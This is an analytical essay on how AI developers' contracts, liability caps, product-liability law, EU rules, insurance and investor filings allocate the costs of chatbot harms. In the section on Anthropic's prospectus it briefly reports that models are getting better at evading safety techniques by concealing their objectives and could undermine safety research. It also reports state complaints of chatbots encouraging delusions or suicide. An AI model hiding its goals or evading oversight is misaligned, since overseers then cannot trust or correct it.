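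Claims of ordinary negligence are harder for plaintiffs, because California generally lets businesses such as gyms and ski resorts exclude liability for it. But in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's Supreme Court refused to let a hospital do so. The court considered, among other things, whether the service was important to the public, whether the customer had any bargaining power, and whether he could pay extra for protection against negligence. OpenAI sells no such protection and doesn't negotiate with individuals, but nobody needs a chatbot the way a sick person needs a hospital. Whether OpenAI can exclude liability for ordinary negligence is unsettled, and the answer could depend on whether the user was asking about symptoms or writing a poem.

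Courts can also refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable. California courts require some unfairness both in how the contract was made and in the term itself, though more of one makes up for less of the other. OpenAI offers its terms take-it-or-leave-it, which courts usually treat as mildly unfair. A $100 limit on liability for a death is extremely one-sided. The arbitration clause is easier to defend because users can opt out of it and an arbitrator can award the same damages as a court.

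### Product liability

Product liability could make most of these questions irrelevant, because a manufacturer can't contract out of it for physical injuries. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a driver crashed after his new car's brakes failed. The dealer had limited its liability in the sales contract, but the California Supreme Court held that this made no difference to a claim over a defective product.

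OpenAI's best response is that ChatGPT isn't a product. The law firm Tyson & Mendes describes the Raines' suit as apparently the first to test whether the law can treat a chatbot like a consumer product that caused an injury. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable after two people relied on its mushroom guide and became critically ill. The court reasoned that the ideas in a book aren't a product, and a chatbot's advice about mushrooms looks quite similar to those ideas.

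The Raines' focus on design helps them here. They object to features such as ChatGPT's memory of personal details and the lack of an automatic cut-off, which have no equivalent in a book. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted a similar distinction in a suit over another teenager's death, and let most of the claims against Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, go forward. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning.

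Even if ChatGPT is a product, the Raines have to prove that it was defective and contributed to their son's death. One legal test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Under that test, OpenAI could argue that ending a conversation abruptly may leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. It could also argue that a death after a conversation doesn't prove that the conversation caused it. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. With so many users, some of those people would have died whatever ChatGPT did. But a company that believes the number is that high has more reason to look for a safer design, which needn't be a bare refusal. That same month, a group of clinicians proposed that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by directing the user to people who can help.

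### Claims by the family and other victims

A wrongful death claim belongs to the family, who didn't make the contract, but a release signed by the person who died can still defeat it. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old drowned during a scuba class after signing a release. A California appeals court held that the release also defeated his parents' claim, because he had accepted the risk and the organisers therefore owed him no duty of care. If an adult ChatGPT user's acceptance of "sole risk" were valid, OpenAI could try the same argument against the user's family. The argument is much weaker against the Raines, because their son was a minor and the family can cancel the contract.

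Two lawsuits over the same user's conversations with ChatGPT show how much may depend on who brings the claim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing in state court over her death, and his estate is suing in federal court over his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause his estate's case to wait for hers, according to the Daily Journal (2026). OpenAI can cite its terms against Soelberg's estate, but Adams wasn't a party to them. If the cap were valid, OpenAI could therefore owe millions for her death but only a year's fees for his.

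### The suits by nine states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the October complaints as coordinated, with long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. Their examples include ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

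The arbitration clause, class waiver and liability cap don't bar these suits, for the same reason that the grill operator's arbitration agreement didn't bind a federal agency in the *Waffle House* case. The sums can also far exceed a user's fees. Arizona's consumer fraud law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so 1,000 violations could cost $10 million.

The terms may still matter as evidence. OpenAI can point out that it warned every user that answers might be wrong. The states can reply that a warning in terms hardly anyone reads doesn't correct a misleading public claim. They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", a claim that is hard to reconcile with a contract that supplies it "as is". The warnings in the main terms cover inaccurate, incomplete or offensive answers but not emotional dependence or self-harm, so they are a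 weak defence to the states' most serious allegations.

A private suit filed the day before raises similar issues about children's data. A mother and her two children brought it as a proposed class action, so OpenAI's class waiver could matter a great deal. But the children may be able to cancel that waiver along with the rest of the contract.

### Statutes that limit what a contract can do

European legislators have restricted these clauses more than American courts have. California's AB 316 often comes up in the same discussions, but it does something different.

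| Law | When it applies | Effect on a developer's contract |
|---|---|---|
| EU unfair terms directive | Since the 1990s | Unfair standard terms don't bind consumers |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026 | A producer can't limit or exclude its liability to an injured person |
| EU AI Act | In stages since February 2025 | Most duties apply whatever the parties agree |
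| California's AB 316 | Since January 1, 2026 | None directly; it removes one defence in court |

The unfair terms directive's list of suspect clauses begins with those that limit a seller's liability for a consumer's death or injury. British law bans such clauses outright if the seller was negligent. OpenAI's European terms state that it doesn't limit its liability where doing so would be unlawful.

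The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, explicitly treats software as a product, including cloud-based AI. It replaces a 1985 directive whose application to software was unclear. An injured person still has to show a defect, but a court can presume one if the developer withholds relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

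The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. If ChatGPT's instructions ruined a Munich woman's home espresso machine, she might have a claim even if OpenAI had capped its liability in her contract. The kitchen fitters who lost $1.5 million over misread prices would have no claim under it, because the directive doesn't compensate businesses for purely financial losses.

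The directive may not cover every dangerous answer either. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a newspaper was a defective product because its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The court held that the column was a service and not part of the product. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to the newspaper, while an injured user would reply that the software itself produced the advice. European courts will have to decide which argument is right.

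The directive also doesn't apply to products that were already on the market, so it can't help someone hurt by ChatGPT in its current form. But according to the preamble, an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, and replacing the underlying model would probably qualify.

If a deployer builds a defective model into its own product, the injured person can claim from both the deployer and the model's developer. The directive protects only that person, so the companies' contract can still decide who ultimately pays. Suppose a patient in Madrid wins €400,000 from Anthropic because a clinic's chatbot gave her dangerous advice. Anthropic couldn't use its liability cap against her, but it could ask the clinic to reimburse it if the clinic had broken the usage policy.

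In California, AB 316 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That would rule out the argument the tribunal thought Air Canada was making about its chatbot. But the statute doesn't mention contracts, and it expressly preserves other defences, including causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. It would therefore have little effect on OpenAI's answer to the Raines, which blamed Adam's use of ChatGPT rather than the model's autonomy.

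### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties by what each company does. Suppose a firm in Dublin builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, and a supermarket chain uses it to rank job applicants. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use. The Dublin firm is the tool's "provider" and must manage its risks, document and test it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The supermarket chain is the "deployer" and must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it is using AI. EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone these high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

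As the model's provider, OpenAI must give the Dublin firm technical documentation, assess and reduce the serious risks of its most capable models, and report serious incidents. It can make the firm pay for certain lawsuits, but it can't transfer these duties to the firm by contract.

Under European law, a business that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk AI system takes over the provider's duties, unless the two divide them differently by contract. If a business turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help it, unless the provider has clearly ruled out such a change. A ban in a usage policy can therefore reduce a developer's legal duties in Europe as well as its exposure to lawsuits.

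The Act mostly relies on regulators and fines, and gives an injured person no general right to compensation. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. But under the new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, unless the developer proves otherwise.

### Why the terms may still protect developers

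Nobody knows how an American appeals court would apply these doctrines to a chatbot, but courts usually enforce online terms that a user clearly accepted. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped California from treating most class waivers in consumer arbitration clauses as unconscionable. Courts also enforce online terms in injury cases. Georgia and John McGinty were badly hurt in a 2022 crash while riding in an Uber. A New Jersey appeals court sent their case to arbitration in 2024 because Georgia had accepted Uber's terms in its food delivery app, although she said her daughter had clicked the button while ordering dinner.

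OpenAI's clause is similarly broad and covers any claim "relating to" its services. If a mother with her own ChatGPT account sued over her son's use of his, OpenAI might cite the clause against her. Walt Disney made a similar argument in 2024, when a widower sued over his wife's fatal allergic reaction at a restaurant in one of its resorts. Disney argued that he had agreed to arbitration when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service, but dropped the argument after a public outcry. Concern for its reputation may therefore limit a developer's use of its terms more than the law does, at least in cases that make the news.

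Companies outside the contract can't always enforce its arbitration clause. In September 2026, a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users into arbitration over their antitrust claims, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Microsoft is also a defendant in some of the coordinated suits over deaths and injuries.

A clause can save a developer money even if a court would probably strike it out. Suppose an adult with a $300,000 injury claim has a 50% chance of proving it, and her lawyer would receive a third of any award. The lawyer can expect $50,000, enough to justify a case that costs $40,000 to bring. If there is also a 50% chance that the court upholds the liability cap, the expected fee falls to about $25,000 and the lawyer turns her down. For a $6 million death claim, the expected fee would still be about $500,000.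 The terms may therefore prevent many smaller lawsuits, without the public ever hearing of them, but do little to stop lawsuits like the Raines'.

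## The same risks in safety reports, insurance and investor filings

Developers also describe their risks in safety reports, in insurance applications and, if they sell shares to the public, in the warnings they must give investors. They have different reasons to exaggerate or play down a risk in each document, so a judgment that appears in all of them is more likely to be sincere.

### Weapons, hacking and wrong answers

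The big developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable, and system cards, which report how a particular model did in tests. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and penalised false statements about catastrophic risks.

These frameworks deal with enormous harms. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracked biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI that improves itself, but not wrong answers or copyright infringement.

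Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone with a basic technical education make a biological weapon. In one of its trials, people wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those with Claude scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic responded with filters that scan conversations and block dangerous answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that an early version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The company has since built versions that need less computing.

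In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares. In it, the company warned that its best models could give useful help to people seeking dangerous weapons and that its safeguards might fail, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" hacking capability. This was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a whole attack. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic told investors criminals had already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks and that misuse in biology could do even more harm.

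OpenAI has also been fairly open about false statements. In September 2025 it reported that a small GPT-5 model answered 26% of questions wrong in a test of obscure facts, compared with 75% for an older model. The newer model made fewer errors because it declined to answer about half the questions, and it got slightly fewer right than the older one. The test is deliberately hard, so these error rates are much higher than a typical user would see.

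| Risk | What the developer reports | Safeguards | What the contract forbids | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Anthropic: its best models could give useful help | Refusals, filters, account bans | Any work on such weapons | The deployer must cover claims against Anthropic over its users' misuse, without a cap |
| Cyber attacks | Anthropic: criminals already use AI in major attacks. OpenAI: "High" capability | Refusals, filters, account bans, identity checks for security professionals | Attacks without the system owner's permission | The deployer, on the same terms |
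| False statements | OpenAI: 26% wrong on a hard test | Training models to admit doubt; warnings | Deliberate deception, but not errors | The user or deployer who relied on the answer |

The usage policies are fairly consistent with the safety reports. Anthropic and OpenAI ban the kinds of misuse that worry them most, and they spend money enforcing the bans.

The payment clauses fit much less well. Both companies promise to pay without limit for some copyright claims, a risk that OpenAI's framework didn't track. They promise nothing about wrong answers, although OpenAI has measured and published how often its models give them.

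Part of this mismatch comes from the size of the harms. A $2 million pricing error is far too small to count as severe harm, so its absence from a safety framework doesn't mean the developer thinks it unlikely. Contracts give developers little protection against a catastrophe, because even an uncapped indemnity is worth no more than the customer's assets. If the victims of an attack planned with Claude won $10 billion from Anthropic, a deployer with $2 million in assets could reimburse at most 0.02% of it.

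Anthropic would have to pay almost all of that itself, and victims would bear whatever it couldn't pay. This gives it a good reason to build filters even though its contract puts the cost of misuse on somebody else. The filters are better evidence that Anthropic takes the risk seriously than the indemnity is, because they use computing power and sometimes annoy paying customers.

### What insurers will cover

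An insurer has to price a developer's risks, and it can lose money if the price is too low. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, Financial Times, 2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. One of the reporters' sources put the amount much lower, but all of them agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI might have to pay, according to Insurance Journal. $300 million is a fifth of the settlement Anthropic had just reached with authors.

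OpenAI was considering setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It discussed using a "captive", an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself (PYMNTS). OpenAI's investors would still bear any loss, because a captive organises the money without spreading the risk. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards the authors' settlement, and it later confirmed in its prospectus that insurance hadn't paid for all of it (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

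Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan).

The main problem is correlation, meaning that many customers may suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover against AI errors to each of 1,000 deployers, and each deployer has a 1% chance per year of losing the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so it is quite safe if it keeps $25 million available.

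Now suppose that all 1,000 deployers use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that hits all of them. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. If investors want 8% a year for keeping the money available, that adds $2 million to the total premiums when the risks are independent and $80 million when they are correlated. Each deployer would pay $12,000 in the first case and $90,000 in the second, although its expected loss is $10,000 in both.

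Real losses would fall somewhere in between. An insurer can reduce its risk by covering customers of several developers, but a few developers supply most of the market, and rival models sometimes share weaknesses. Insurers manage a similar problem with hurricanes by spreading the risk around the world and studying a century of storms. But they have only a few years of AI claims to study, and models change every few months.

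Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same point to the Financial Times in November 2025. He said insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

Some insurers are also withdrawing from ordinary AI risks. The same newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

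These exclusions matter most to deployers. Anthropic owed nothing to the software company that misread the worktop prices, so the company might have counted on its insurance. If its insurer had added an exclusion for AI, the company would have to pay the whole loss itself. A deployer's uncapped indemnity is also worth less to the developer if no insurer covers it. The risks developers have passed to deployers may become increasingly hard to insure.

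Some insurers do cover AI failures. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London that pays when a customer's AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial test. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time in that test, the customer bears the ordinary 5% of errors and is covered only if the error rate rises. A developer could make a similar promise about a particular task, but none of the big developers does so in its public terms.

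Inability to pay is a weak explanation for that. EconoFact, a publication that explains economic policy, argued that AI companies have to cover legal costs with insurance and investors' money because they aren't yet profitable. That no longer describes Anthropic well. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand by late October 2026 and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. In November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $79 billion before fees.

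Anthropic could easily pay for the fitters' $1.5 million loss. It could not pay if the same flaw caused that loss at 100,000 customers, which would cost $150 billion. But it could promise accuracy and keep its cap of 12 months' fees, which would limit what it owed all customers together to about a year's revenue. It took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a simultaneous failure would seriously damage its finances but probably wouldn't bankrupt it. However, it also has about $800 billion in computing commitments to pay for, by Mowshowitz's estimate.

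### What companies tell investors

A company's incentives in a prospectus are almost the reverse of those in a customer contract. Under a 1933 American law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if it left out an important risk, without having to show that it meant to mislead them. Because nobody sues over an unnecessary warning, the company lists every risk its lawyers can think of. In a customer contract, it avoids promising anything it might have to pay for.

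Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Its risk factors section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook, and prospectuses have grown since. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, so length is a poor measure of how dangerous a company thinks its product is. SpaceX is a more useful comparison because it also develops an AI model, Grok. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that SpaceX used 38 pages for its risk factors and Anthropic used 93.

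Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well they are aligned as a result. Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect its misalignment (Nolan).

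This warning is hard to reconcile with the terms for agents. Individual customers accept Claude's "Actions" at their own risk, on the assumption that they can supervise what it does. But Anthropic, which employs many of the people who know most about Claude, told investors that it may itself find supervision harder.

Readers disagree about whether the filing was alarming or bland. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thought Anthropic had greatly played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misalignment as a routine problem. Both views are defensible, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Anthropic gave investors no probabilities, and a statement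 that something "could" happen is equally true whether the chance is 20% or one in a million.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains instead that the filing covers the dangers to shareholders but includes little about the dangers to everyone else. The law requires this focus on shareholders. Anthropic described a catastrophe mostly as something that could lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. It also warned that an accident at another developer could harm its business by turning the public against AI (Ortutay). A prospectus is therefore decent evidence of which harms a developer expects to pay for, but weaker evidence of those it considers worst.

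The most useful disclosures are the specific ones. Anthropic told investors about its uncapped indemnities and the rising cost of insurance for its directors and officers (Sellers). The company, or at least its legal team, evidently regards those indemnities as a real liability. It also warned that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. A company that expects such demands probably grants some of them, which supports the suspicion that large customers get better terms than the public ones.

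Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have warned investors about AI for years, in more general terms. In recent annual reports, Microsoft mentioned flawed algorithms and biased data, Alphabet mentioned unintended uses that harm privacy or employment, and Meta mentioned misinformation, bias and copyright claims. All three warned that such problems could lead to legal liability. The warnings are too vague to show whether any of the companies considers wrong answers a bigger risk than copyright.

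Microsoft stated in its annual report for the year to June 2024 that its indemnities to customers, including those for intellectual property, had had no material effect on its finances. That year included the first nine months of its copyright promise for Copilot, so the statement is some evidence that the promise cost little. But Microsoft earned $88 billion that year and could have spent $100 million on customers' copyright disputes without having to mention it.

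OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 (CBS News) and doesn't appear to have published a prospectus yet. When it does, investors can check whether the prospectus describes ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users as a risk. OpenAI's consumer terms don't warn about emotional dependence, and it would be strange if shareholders got a fuller warning than users.

### Ordinary software contracts

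A developer's terms may resemble everybody else's simply because its lawyers copied them. The best available test of this is *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, in which the lawyer Olga Mack compared AI vendors' contracts with ordinary contracts for online software. It was published by CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, and uses data from TermScout, a company that rates how fair contracts are.

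| Clause | AI contracts | Ordinary software contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Lets the vendor use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| Covers customers against intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |

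Liability caps are almost as common in ordinary software contracts as in AI ones, so a developer's decision to cap its liability shows very little about AI. Most online software contracts set the cap at 12 months' fees, according to TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet)*, and so do Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. Copying or convention is enough to explain the clause.

By contrast, AI vendors offer the documentation warranty less than half as often, although it promises only that the product will do what the manual describes. It is hard to write a manual for a product that users can ask anything, and a vendor that isn't sure what its model will do has a good reason to leave the warranty out. OpenAI offers it to businesses and Anthropic doesn't. Google and AWS also omit it, but they do so in their general cloud terms, so AI isn't the reason.

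Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts, but if the percentages all come from the same set, there were at least 24. With 24 contracts, 21 would have capped the vendor's liability and four would have had the documentation warranty. The true number could be larger (48 would also fit), but 24 is a useful worst case for the sample size.

With only 24 contracts, the difference in liability caps could easily be due to chance. The difference in documentation warranties would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred such samples, and the difference in data rights even less often. The result for compliance with laws is borderline. These calculations assume a random sample, but Mack describes hers only as "a sampling".

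The study has other limits. Mack doesn't name the vendors, and many may be deployers that build on someone else's model, which would explain why only a third offered an intellectual property indemnity when the largest developers all do. She writes that AI vendors' caps tend to be below industry norms but gives no amounts. By March 2026, when she published *From Boilerplate to Architecture* (Mack, 2026), she was chief executive of TermScout, which rates contracts and so benefits if customers worry about unfair ones.

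Some bans that look specific to AI are much older. For years, anyone who installed Apple's iTunes agreed not to use it to develop biological weapons, a clause that came from American export law. Sun Microsystems warned in its Java licence that the software wasn't meant for running nuclear facilities. A ban on biological weapons in an AI company's usage policy is therefore weak evidence by itself that the company is concerned about them, but Anthropic has also built filters to detect people trying to design such weapons, which Apple never did.

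The most informative clauses are those with no obvious precedent in software contracts, because somebody at the company had to decide what they should contain rather than copy a standard clause. TermScout, for example, doesn't yet score provisions on training data, transparency and algorithmic accountability because there is too little agreed practice to compare them with, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist*.

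These clauses include Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review medical and financial advice, OpenAI's exclusion for synthetic voices, and the requirement that customers keep copyright filters switched on. The ban on training other models on output is a mixed case. Software companies have long forbidden customers to build competing products, but OpenAI added its own wording about contractors and scoring answers. OpenAI's clause on dots is the newest. OpenAI could borrow from old rules about stolen passwords, but there were none about software that decides what to buy.

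Customers have asked for the accuracy promises that public terms lack. Thoughtriver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that makes contract-review software, lists disclosure of AI use and limits on training with customer data among the clauses becoming standard. It lists accuracy warranties, liability for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and indemnities for training data among those still in dispute.
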